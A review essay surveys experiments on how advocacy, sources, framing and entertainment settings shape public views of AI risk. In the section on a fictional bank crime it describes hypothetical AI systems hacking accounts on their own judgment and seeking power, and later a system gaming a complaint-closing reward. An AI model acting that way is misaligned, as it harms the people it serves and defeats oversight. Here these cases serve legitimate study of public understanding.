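Many scientists worry that they will lose the public's trust if they campaign. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this on 1,235 Americans, a nationally representative sample according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Participants read a biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. According to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, the versions ranged from the finding that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to recommendations such as limiting emissions from coal plants.

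One of the researchers reported in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that people found Wilson about as credible when he called for action on climate change, or for cuts at coal plants, as when he only described the evidence. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants. Conservatives trusted him less whether or not he recommended anything.

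Each version had only about 200 readers, if the groups were equal. A comparison between two groups of that size will often miss a difference smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, so the experiment is good evidence against a large loss of credibility but not against a small one. The posts were also mild. Each promoted an interview that participants never saw, and nobody watched Wilson speak at a rally or read an opinion piece by him. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes a commentary on the study by the climate scientist Simon Donner, who warned colleagues not to treat the study as a “green light”.

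Advocacy may have hurt Wilson so little partly because readers already assumed he had an agenda. *Controversy matters*, a study of scientists who advocate, cites an experiment in which people thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when he only reported findings. They thought so more strongly when he proposed a solution.

In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) ran a later test in the Netherlands using Kotcher's measure of credibility. They analysed answers from 996 people who had read an article by a fictional professor on how replacing garden tiles with plants cools a city. The professor gave only the facts in one version, while in the other he added that he had removed his own tiles, told everyone to do the same and called on the government to help. Readers of the campaigning version found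 him slightly more credible, mostly because they thought he cared more, but they were no more likely to feel called to change their own gardens.

The campaigning version was also longer and more personal, so the added credibility may have come from the professor's story about his garden. Although few people have strong feelings about garden tiles, the campaigning version still slightly polarized its readers, raising the professor's credibility among those who were worried about climate change and lowering it among those who weren't.

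Other experiments have found that some messages lower trust in scientific sources. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a plan for a large American trial, cites a 2020 study in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they were doing. Taking sides in party politics seems riskier still. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke describes an experiment on the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and asked for fewer of its articles on Covid vaccines, while Biden supporters' trust hardly rose.

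Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues reviewed the international research in *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*. They found no consistent evidence that advocacy raises or lowers trust, and only modest effects in either direction, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*.

All of this research is about climate change or a journal's endorsement, so it is only a rough guide to AI. It suggests that Hinton can call for independent testing of AI models without losing much trust, because few people object to testing. Calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence is more like Wilson's call for nuclear plants, and might reduce trust more. Hinton's appearance at a briefing organized by Bernie Sanders may also have reduced Republicans' trust in him somewhat, although the senators invited came from both parties.

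Most of these experiments measured what people thought of the scientist, not whether he changed their minds about anything else. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky made this point to Eos about Kotcher's study. The Dutch readers are a small example, since they found the campaigning professor more credible but felt no more called to change their gardens.

### The same facts about AI from two sources

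In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) measured opinions about AI among 2,142 Americans, whom they randomly divided into five groups. Two groups read that AI could greatly reduce the energy that buildings use. Two read that AI uses so much energy that adding it to every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses. Within each pair, one group's text credited the facts to a scientist or scientific study, and the other's to "a recent news article". The fifth group read nothing.

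Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that had read nothing averaged 8.5. The table gives the other groups' differences from that group, after adjustment for characteristics such as age and previous use of AI.

| Message | Credited to science | Credited to news |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

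The content of the message changed opinions by 20 to 30 points, while the source changed them by about two points at most. The source also had little effect on people's views on regulating AI companies or subsidizing AI for heating and cooling systems. Brodeur and colleagues found only one clear effect of the source, which was that good news from a scientist made people about nine points keener on an AI-enabled fridge than the same news from an article. They tested so many outcomes that this result could easily be due to chance.

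They also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness had about the same effect, but changing the content made a large difference.

Hinton's name may still make a difference, because the scientist in this experiment had no name, face, institution or prize, and appeared only in phrases such as “the scientist further notes”. The news version gave the same scientific estimates, so readers could assume that a scientist had produced them, and the experiment in effect compared science with news about science. Hoogeveen and colleagues did nearly the opposite, combining a vivid contrast between speakers with statements that had no content to judge. The two results are compatible if the source matters more when people have less other information to judge by.

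People who had read any of the four texts rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than people who had read nothing, by about four to five points out of 100. They had just learned several facts, so presumably the texts made them aware of how much they didn't know. Asking readers how well they understand AI risk is therefore a poor way to find out whether an article taught them anything.

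### Angry experts on Weibo

*Expertise and emotion* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in China in which 102 university students saw fake screenshots from the social network Weibo. The team based the accounts on real ones, each with more than 300,000 followers, but removed the names and photographs. People who rated the accounts beforehand considered six of them highly expert and six not. ChatGPT wrote the posts, all critical of AI, and the team translated and edited them. Every student saw both calm and highly emotional posts from both kinds of account.

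The students rated AI as more useful after reading criticism from experts than from non-experts (4.77 against 4.58 on a seven-point scale). They also rated it as more useful after reading emotional posts than calm ones (4.83 against 4.52). Emotional posts also made the students more anxious about AI, and the increase was larger when the post came from an expert.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the students distrusted experts and reacted against them. This is possible, but there are simpler explanations. Some of the expert profiles belonged to executives of AI companies or to people who regularly recommended AI products, and students could take such a profile as a sign that AI is useful. They could also take an expert's fear as a sign that the technology is powerful. A student could well conclude that AI is both more dangerous and more useful. Sceptics make roughly this point when they complain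 that extinction warnings advertise the companies' products.

The differences are small. Students rated AI as more useful after reading posts from experts than after reading posts from others, but the experiment can't show that critical posts made AI seem more useful than before, because students gave ratings only after reading. It also doesn't test fame, because all the accounts were popular and the students saw no real names.

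### Seven news items about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to make the public more aware of threats such as AI, tested real news about extinction on 350 Americans in April 2023, just before Hinton left Google. It recruited them through the survey platform Prolific and gave each group of 50 a different article or video. Before and after, participants listed three events that might cause human extinction in the next century, estimated how likely AI was to cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The Observatory used the lists to work out how many people had become more aware of the risk.

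| News item | Share who became more aware | Rise in average estimate (percentage points) | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| TIME, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| TIME, by Barten and Yampolskiy | not stated | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |

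The Observatory thinks the items from CNBC, CNN and TIME may have done well partly because they featured well-known people or university professors. The results can't establish that, because the items also differed in outlet, length and argument. At least 80% of participants put some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. Longer articles also tended to have larger effects. *The Economist*'s item did best on two of the three measures, although the Observatory doesn't list it among those with well-known people.

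The two TIME essays are the most useful comparison because the outlet was the same. Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superhuman AI would kill everyone, was the better-known name, and his essay raised the average estimate by 11 points, while the other essay raised it by 4. But the essays made different arguments, and with only 50 people giving estimates, a few very high answers can raise the average a great deal. The essays also raised concern equally, and if Yudkowsky's fame had made his readers more afraid, it should have affected their concern as well.

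With groups this small, chance could explain much of the difference between outlets. The 18-point gap between 48% and 30% has a margin of error of about 19 points. The Observatory also had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing news about AI. People who have just read about AI and extinction will put AI on a list of possible causes a few minutes later, and some will guess what the researchers hope to find. The surveys can't show whether the change lasted a week, and they didn't test whether anybody understood how AI might cause extinction.

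The Observatory had run similar surveys in December 2022. Comparing the answers people gave before they saw any news item, it found that the share who mentioned AI had risen from 6.9% to 12.3%, and reported this as growth of 178%. The correct figure is 78%:

(12.3 − 6.9) / 6.9 = 0.78

The later share is 178% of the earlier one, which is probably where the error came from. The Observatory attributes the rise to news coverage of ChatGPT. That is plausible, but the two surveys had different respondents, and the open letter asking for a pause in AI training appeared between them.

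### A trial with a real AI scientist

None of these experiments randomly varied whether a message carried a real AI scientist's name, so none can show how Hinton's fame affects readers. Running such an experiment would not be especially difficult.

An experiment to separate the effect of fame from that of expertise would give all participants the same text but vary its source. A third would read it as Hinton's words, with his photograph and the labels "Nobel laureate" and "godfather of AI". Another third would read it as the words of a real AI researcher who knows the subject about as well but is unknown to the public, also with a photograph. The rest would read it as a news article that quotes nobody. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of fame, including the prize and the nickname, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of having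 an expert at all. Hinton and the other researcher should both approve the text beforehand, so that no participant reads an invented quotation.

Half of each group should read a version that gives only a number, such as a 10% chance of extinction. The other half should read a version of the same length that explains how a system with a harmless goal might take control from people. If the source matters mainly when people can't judge the content, Hinton's name should have more effect on those who see only the number. A separate group should read about an unrelated topic, to measure what people believe without either warning.

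The questions afterwards should cover more than fear. Participants could rank AI among other public problems and guess how many AI researchers think extinction is at least 10% likely. The trial's organizers could compare those guesses with surveys of researchers. Participants could also read about two break-ins by an AI agent, one ordered by a criminal and one that nobody wanted, then explain how the unwanted one might have happened and choose a remedy for each. It would be best to ask all this only after the reading, since earlier questions would reveal the subject, and to ask again two weeks later. At the end, participants should say whether they had already heard of Hinton, since some will know he is famous only from the word "godfather".

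Brodeur and colleagues planned for at least 394 people per group, enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The number needed is roughly

people per group = 16 / (difference in standard deviations)²

Their results suggest that a messenger's effect may be smaller than that. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,600 people per source, or 4,800 for all three, plus a control group that reads about something else. Testing whether fame matters more for the number than for the explanation would take about four times as many, if that difference were also 0.1.

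Even a trial of this size would miss one of the main effects of a famous name, which is to attract readers, because it would pay everyone to read the text. Outside an experiment, people use the headline to decide what to read. A news site could show half its visitors a headline with Hinton's name and the other half one with the unknown researcher's name, then ask everyone in both groups what they had learned, including those who never opened the article.

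Hinton's name might lower the share of readers who understand the article but raise the total number who do. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 visitors open the article when it has his name on it, and 30 of them can then explain how misalignment might arise. Suppose also that with the unknown researcher's name, 40 open it and 16 can explain. A smaller share of Hinton's readers would understand the problem, 30% against 40%, perhaps because some came only for him, but almost twice as many people would understand it overall.

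## Experiments on the message: extinction, everyday harm and personal stories

Brodeur and colleagues varied both the content of a text about AI and the source it credited, and found that the content changed opinions far more than the source. An editor who decides to feature Hinton still has to choose which danger to cover and whether to focus on one person's life or the broader situation. Researchers have tested several of these choices, but most asked readers how worried they were, and few asked what they had understood.

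### Do readers have room for two worries?

In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about “tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today”. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that discusses the editorial, also quotes its claim that “fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive”. The reasoning is that attention is limited, so someone frightened of extinction will care less about harms such as a biased hiring program. Extinction appears in too few articles to have displaced newspaper coverage of other harms, but reading about it could still make people think less about them.

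At first, the only evidence was indirect. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which followed months of extinction warnings, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group up to then. But three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI summit that November concerned extinction or related dangers. None of this can show what would have happened without the warnings.

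Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants saw five items about existential risk, five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. They ran the experiment on 3,000 Americans in February 2024, on 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and on 4,800 Americans in June.

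In February, participants rated how likely AI was to “cause or be capable of causing” various problems. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In May they asked about each separately, and in June they asked all three questions.

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many, a few will look true by luck, so they calculated a stricter p-value for each. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and the usual cutoff is 0.05.

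| Judgment | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Stricter p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale | 0.01 |
| | June | +0.31 on a 1–10 scale | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale | 0.22 |
| | June | +0.14 on a 1–10 scale | 0.56 |
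| Immediate harm is likely | May | +0.36 on a 1–10 scale | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 on a 1–10 scale | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | May | −0.42 on a 1–10 scale | 0.051 |
| | June | +0.11 on a 1–10 scale | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive, although only one of the six is statistically significant. Most would be negative if extinction stories distracted readers from immediate harms. The one negative estimate comes from May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That result narrowly misses statistical significance and did not recur in June, when the figures were consistent with a drop of at most about 0.2 points out of 10. But in May half the sample was British, and each participant rated one harm of each kind instead of the whole list, so chance may not be the only reason the results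 differ.

The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the finding when it concludes that the distraction claim “simply is not true”. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not “automatically” come at the expense of present ones.

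Rating scales are also an easy test of whether one concern displaces another, because a participant can rate every danger highly. Newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time, so institutions could still neglect present harms even if readers don't. The strongest version of *Nature*'s complaint was about what governments would do, which this experiment did not measure.

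Oddly, participants rated the impact of existential harm about the same as that of immediate harm, though they thought it less likely. Anyone who took the question literally should have rated human extinction as far worse than biased software. Perhaps participants gave high scores to everything, or found extinction too remote to judge. Either way, the headlines made people somewhat more worried, but there was little sign that they had thought about what extinction would mean.

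### What a frightening text leaves unchanged

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people packets of reading rather than five headlines, and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test. The 97 people left in the "Doomsday" group had read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. They did not change their minds about how much users or developers were to blame when AI caused harm. Surprisingly, given what they had read, it remained unclear whether they had become more afraid of losing control of AI.

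The drop in confidence matters because independent testing is the remedy Hinton recommends. A warning that makes testing seem hopeless could weaken support for it. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the later questions may have led to gloomier answers regardless of the reading. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because they asked the same question both times.

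The experiment mainly tested humanlike language. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. In one version, they read that nobody fully understands how the models “think and make the decisions they do”, and in the other, that nobody understands “the mechanisms behind them”. For most outcomes, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions. However, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) found in a German experiment that machine-like wording increased trust in AI, so wording may affect some attitudes.

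There is therefore little evidence that following Weiss-Blatt's advice not to write that AI "wants" things prevents alarm, at least when people read only a single article. The advice could still be good because a reader who takes "wants" literally may misunderstand how training produces the behaviour, which Hou and colleagues did not test.

### Eighteen messages in competition

Campaigners need to know which danger will get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

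They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions, and each question displayed four of the messages at random. Participants chose the message that would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative, and the one that would make them least likely to. A simple way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times shown

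With this many participants, each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people chose a message as the most motivating 1,200 times and as the least motivating 500 times, it would score +0.2. A message would score zero if people chose it as the most motivating as often as the least.

The method has an advantage over ordinary ratings because people can't call everything very important, but its scores are only relative. One of the 18 messages would come last even if all of them would lead people to protest in the streets, or if none would get anybody to sign a petition.

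Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. One low-scoring message, “AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore”, pulled down the average for mental health. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message could make a whole theme look unpopular.

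The test measured what people predicted they would do. It did not measure whether they believed a message or learned anything from it, and nobody had to actually sign a petition. A person may well think AI could cause extinction and still find a message about her child's safety more motivating. In focus groups for the same project, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

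In an experiment on job warnings, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed 2,440 American adults forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but hardly changed their support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income. Even if jobs are the most effective of the six themes, warnings about them may not change people's attitudes much.

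Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy, two at the Seismic Foundation, one at the campaign agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want the public to demand AI regulation, and they take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to test poorly, although the result supports their strategy of campaigning on everyday harms. They hope that laws prompted by suicides linked to chatbots, for example, would require testing and audits that also reduce catastrophic risk. This strategy might produce the right policy without most of its supporters knowing why it is needed. They admit that it could also produce little more than age limits on chatbots.

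They attribute the poor showing of existential risk to people having no experience to compare it with. The breach of Hugging Face has since provided some. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people registered their reactions to a script about AI risk moment by moment. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the three names with a plain account of the breach, which most participants had never heard of. Engagious reports a “sizable persuasive effect” and says the later dangers no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

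This comes closest to a direct comparison between famous warners and an event, and the event worked better. But it was not a proper experiment, because Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, did not assign people to versions at random and published no scores. The three men also run AI companies, which gives listeners a reason to distrust them that does not apply to Hinton. Participants in the July round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they feared catastrophe, so persuading people of the danger may matter less for policy than campaigners assume.

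### "Your income" and "economies everywhere"

Telling a story about AI through an individual may not make it feel more relevant to readers, even if everyday harms appeal to people because they are personal. The closest test of this in AI news is a 2022 experiment by Alex Kirkpatrick, Jay Hmielowski and Amanda Boyd. Americans read a story about AI's economic threat that referred either to “your income” or to “economies everywhere”, as the University of Florida's *How the Perceived Economic Risk of Workplace AI Affects Sharing* explains. The issue felt more relevant to readers' own lives when the story referred to “economies everywhere” than when it referred to “your income”.

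In *Communicating Proximity*, a dissertation that appears to report the same experiment, Kirkpatrick calls the two versions episodic and thematic, the terms Iyengar used. The result contradicted the study's theory, which predicts that a concrete, personal version will make a remote subject feel nearer. One possible explanation is that a reader who feels secure in her job can dismiss a claim about her own income but can't so easily exempt herself from a change in the whole economy.

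Readers who felt the issue was relevant also saw greater economic risks, and those who saw greater risks were more willing to share the story. These links are weaker evidence than the main result because the experiment randomized which story people read, but not how relevant they found it. Someone who already worried about AI would probably score high on all three measures.

Addressing the reader as "you" is different from telling a named person's story, so the experiment is only a rough guide to stories about Hinton. It does show that a broad account of causes and effects can still engage readers. Editors who cut the explanation to make room for a personality may gain less human interest than they expect.

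Research on other subjects also suggests that making a risk personal has limited effects. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Americans spent about six minutes with an AI writing about how cuts to research funding had delayed their own medical care. According to its subtitle, such stories make distant policy risks “feel close”, but feeling close to a problem doesn't necessarily lead to action. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), parents read either a letter about climate change from an imagined person in the future or a plain factual report. Neither generic nor personalized letters increased support for climate policies or willingness to donate, compared with the report.

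### An evening at Harvard

A public talk gives someone warning about AI far more time than a news story does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then answered questions from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

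Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a public event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys. About half worked outside universities, 15% were retired, and only four were undergraduates. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

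The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, because the survey offered only seven ranges and the median could only move by a whole range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. People who had known little about the subject were the most likely to change theirs.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
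|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Like the Existential Risk Observatory's tests of news items, the survey had no control group. Answers were anonymous, but some people may still have guessed what the organizers hoped for. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and those who left unconvinced may have been less inclined to fill in the second. One of the two researchers was also the speaker and had a book to promote.

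The audience was also unlike typical newspaper readers, because they had chosen to attend an event about human extinction. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll. Their typical estimate of the danger was already about ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question.

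Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. This is nearly the opposite of Brodeur and colleagues' finding that people who had read a short text about AI rated themselves as less informed. An hour of argument may help people make up their minds where a short text does not. But this doesn't show that they understood the risk better, because the survey didn't test whether anyone could explain how AI might cause extinction. The evening also left the audience further from the typical opinion of AI researchers. Soares may be right and the researchers wrong, but people wouldn't learn what the field thinks from such an evening.

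### One bank, three causes

Readers can be afraid of AI without knowing whether to fear criminals who use it or the system itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told people about the same crime with different causes to test whether they judge the two cases differently. In every version, an AI system that millions of people use hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank and steals millions of dollars.

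In the misuse version, a malicious user named Henry Brown orders the AI to break into the bank. In another, Brown asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own that hacking is the best way. In the most extreme version, Brown mentions that he needs money for a political campaign, and the AI starts to seek power for itself and steals the money to gain influence. Just over 50 people read each version and rated, from 0 to 100, how much Brown and the AI had each caused the loss and how much each was to blame.

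| Version | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People clearly distinguished misuse from misalignment. They blamed Brown much more than the AI when he ordered the crime, and blamed the AI more when he hadn't. But they barely distinguished an AI that commits a crime to fulfill a harmless request from one that develops a goal of its own. This difference matters to researchers because a system that seeks power for itself would presumably be harder to correct than one that misjudged what Brown would accept. Hinton's carbon dioxide story begins with the milder failure, but readers may remember it as the more extreme one.

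These readers had an unusually easy task because the text told them who had intended what and called Brown "malicious" when he was. News stories often leave this out, especially in the first days, when nobody outside the company knows what the AI's instructions were. The experiment therefore shows that people can use the distinction when a writer makes it plain, but not how many would notice it if a headline just called the AI "rogue".

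Blaming the AI is also of limited use to a reader, because nobody can fine or imprison it. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI. In the misuse version, the company had released the AI despite finding in tests that the system could attack banks, and in the version where Brown asked only for money, the company had skipped the tests. Participants gave the company a large share of the responsibility in both cases. They thought it had caused the loss about as much as Brown had when he ordered the crime, and about as much as the AI had when he didn't. Their ratings of Brown fell, while those of the AI hardly changed.

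A reporter who mentions what the developer knew or failed to test thus gives readers somebody to hold responsible. The general warnings in the Doomsday packet had no such effect on how people assigned responsibility. That survey covered different harms, however, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants to choose a remedy or to explain why an AI might decide to rob a bank. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring such understanding, though of a simpler idea. In a pilot survey, 250 people answered nine questions about what AI is before and after reading a one-sentence definition of it as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. Their scores improved, and the two best definitions also made people less inclined to think of AI as conscious.

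One of the nine questions asked whether AI "is designed to search for patterns in data", which is nearly what participants had just read in the definitions. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect short-term memory. A test of whether readers understand misalignment would have to use a case the article hadn't mentioned. After reading about the bank, for instance, they could explain why an AI rewarded for closing customer complaints might close them without answering them.

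## Warnings beside entertainment: films, talk shows, celebrity signatories and page layout

The people who read about the bank robbery in Carro and Lagnado's experiment saw nothing else alongside it. Outside an experiment, a warning about AI often comes with something lighter. An editor may put it beside a golf story, a producer may turn it into a film, and campaigners may ask a prince to sign it. The effects could be quite different, though critics tend to call all of this trivialization. A golf story only competes with the warning for attention, while a film can change what people think the danger is, and a prince's signature may lead to a headline about him instead of the warning.

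### "Now ... this"

The best-known attack on mixing grave news with light news is *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) by the American media critic Neil Postman. His example was the phrase "Now ... this", which television newsreaders used to move between items. Postman thought viewers learned from it that the last item was unrelated to the next and that they had thought about it long enough. He described a newsreader who reports that nuclear war is inevitable and then promises to be right back after a word from Burger King. He argued that people who see this every night stop taking any of the news seriously.

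Postman argued from examples rather than measurements, but experiments give his argument some support. Dolf Zillmann and colleagues reported in 1994 that viewers judged the bad news in a bulletin less severe when the bulletin closed with an upbeat story. In a 1990 experiment by Norbert Mundorf and colleagues, viewers who had seen a disturbing item remembered less of the news in the next few minutes. A frightening report on AI might therefore interfere more with the story after it than that story interferes with the report. Both experiments used television, where the producer chooses the order, whereas readers on a website choose what to open next.

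The stories that appear beside AI warnings can be as odd a match as any Postman described. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported a call to ban superintelligence because of dangers that included human extinction. In April 2026, Fortune's page for that article also showed a popular story about a golfer who had given his Ryder Cup stipend to charity. The website Military Space News ran AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), about the same event, in a section called "Robo Space", near an item on robotic skin. The second placement seems worse because a reader could easily conclude that superintelligence is a kind of robot, whereas nobody will think that golf has anything to do with it.

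*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, likewise lists the section a story appears in among the things that affect how people see AI. That is plausible, since a story in the business pages suggests a different kind of problem from one in the politics pages.

CNN made a complaint like Postman's in its media newsletter in May 2023, when the one-sentence statement on extinction came out. It said news organizations had treated the statement as “just another headline”, and that some major ones had not put an article about it on their homepages. CNN likened the coverage to that of early 2020, when newsrooms reported on the coronavirus without grasping how serious it was.

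The comparison with the pandemic assumes that the warning about AI is right, which was the question in dispute. It also overlooks that reporters in early 2020 had new cases and deaths to write about every day. The extinction statement contained no new evidence, so by the next morning there was little to add except more reactions. CNN's own article calls for urgency at some length and quotes a computer scientist who compares AI's possible impact to nuclear war, but it never explains how AI could cause an extinction, so a bigger headline would have alarmed readers more without helping them understand the risk.

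Weiss-Blatt thinks the news gave extinction far too much coverage that year, which seems to contradict CNN. Both could be right if newspapers printed many warnings but followed up on hardly any of them.

### What people learn from talk shows

Mixing serious reports with entertainment also has an advantage that Postman undervalued. Many people never choose to read or watch political news, and they see serious reports only when these appear among things they enjoy.

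Baum (2002), in *Sex, Lies, and War*, tested this idea on soft news, the entertainment formats that cover some public affairs. He compared what Americans watched with how closely they had followed several foreign crises. Soft news had drawn the attention of people with little interest in politics, who picked up the information as a by-product of looking for entertainment. This narrowed the gap in attention between them and everyone else.

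AI coverage can be judged by what audiences learn from it as well as by how much attention it attracts. In *Any Good News in Soft News?*, Prior used a survey of 2,358 randomly selected Americans from February and March 2002 to examine whether soft news viewers learned anything. Respondents ranked eight kinds of news, including talk shows such as Oprah Winfrey's and "infotainment" programmes about celebrities, and answered 11 factual questions about political scandals, the war on terrorism and ordinary politics.

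Soft news was less popular than its critics feared. Only 5% of people liked one of the two soft formats best, and 34% actively disliked at least one. But people did know about scandals. When Prior asked which woman had claimed an affair with Congressman Gary Condit, 60% correctly chose the flight attendant from four options. Only 56% knew which party controlled the House of Representatives, and that question had just two options, so about half would have answered correctly by guessing.

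Prior then compared people's preferences with their answers, allowing for education, political interest and other differences. People who liked infotainment were more likely to answer one of the 11 questions correctly, the one about the flight attendant. Those who liked talk shows were more likely to answer four correctly. People who liked national television news did better on all seven questions about scandals and the war, even the scandal questions.

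Prior concluded that evidence of learning from soft news was very limited. That fits the infotainment results but slightly understates the evidence for talk shows, because chance alone would rarely produce evidence of learning in four results out of 11. His survey also recorded which formats people liked, which may differ from what they watched.

In *Soft News and Political Knowledge* (2003), Baum replied that remembering facts for a long time is too strict a definition of learning. People may hear something, change their opinion because of it and then forget the details. This probably happens often with AI. Someone who hears Hinton on a talk show may remember a month later only that he was worried, and may reasonably be more worried as a result. But they still couldn't say what would go wrong or which remedy would help.

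Baum and Jamison (2006), in *The Oprah Effect*, judged news by another standard, whether it helps people vote for the candidate who best fits their preferences. They argued that soft news does this efficiently for people who don't follow politics. This resembles the test of whether a reader's policy views fit the risk she fears, but the choice is harder with AI. A viewer can get some sense of a candidate from a friendly interview, but to choose between customer checks and a different way of training models, she has to know whether she fears criminals or the system itself.

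Some evidence suggests that soft news could also turn people against the remedies that Hinton and Bengio recommend. In *Circling the Wagons*, Baum found that soft news used more human-interest drama and episodic framing than traditional news, used fewer knowledgeable sources, and put more emphasis on possible bad outcomes. He argued that this style makes the least attentive viewers suspicious of an active foreign policy, and tested the idea on opinion about the war in Bosnia. Bengio wants treaties and international institutions, so if soft news has the same effect when it covers AI, a talk show could make its audience more afraid of AI and less willing to support an agreement with China, although nobody has tested this.

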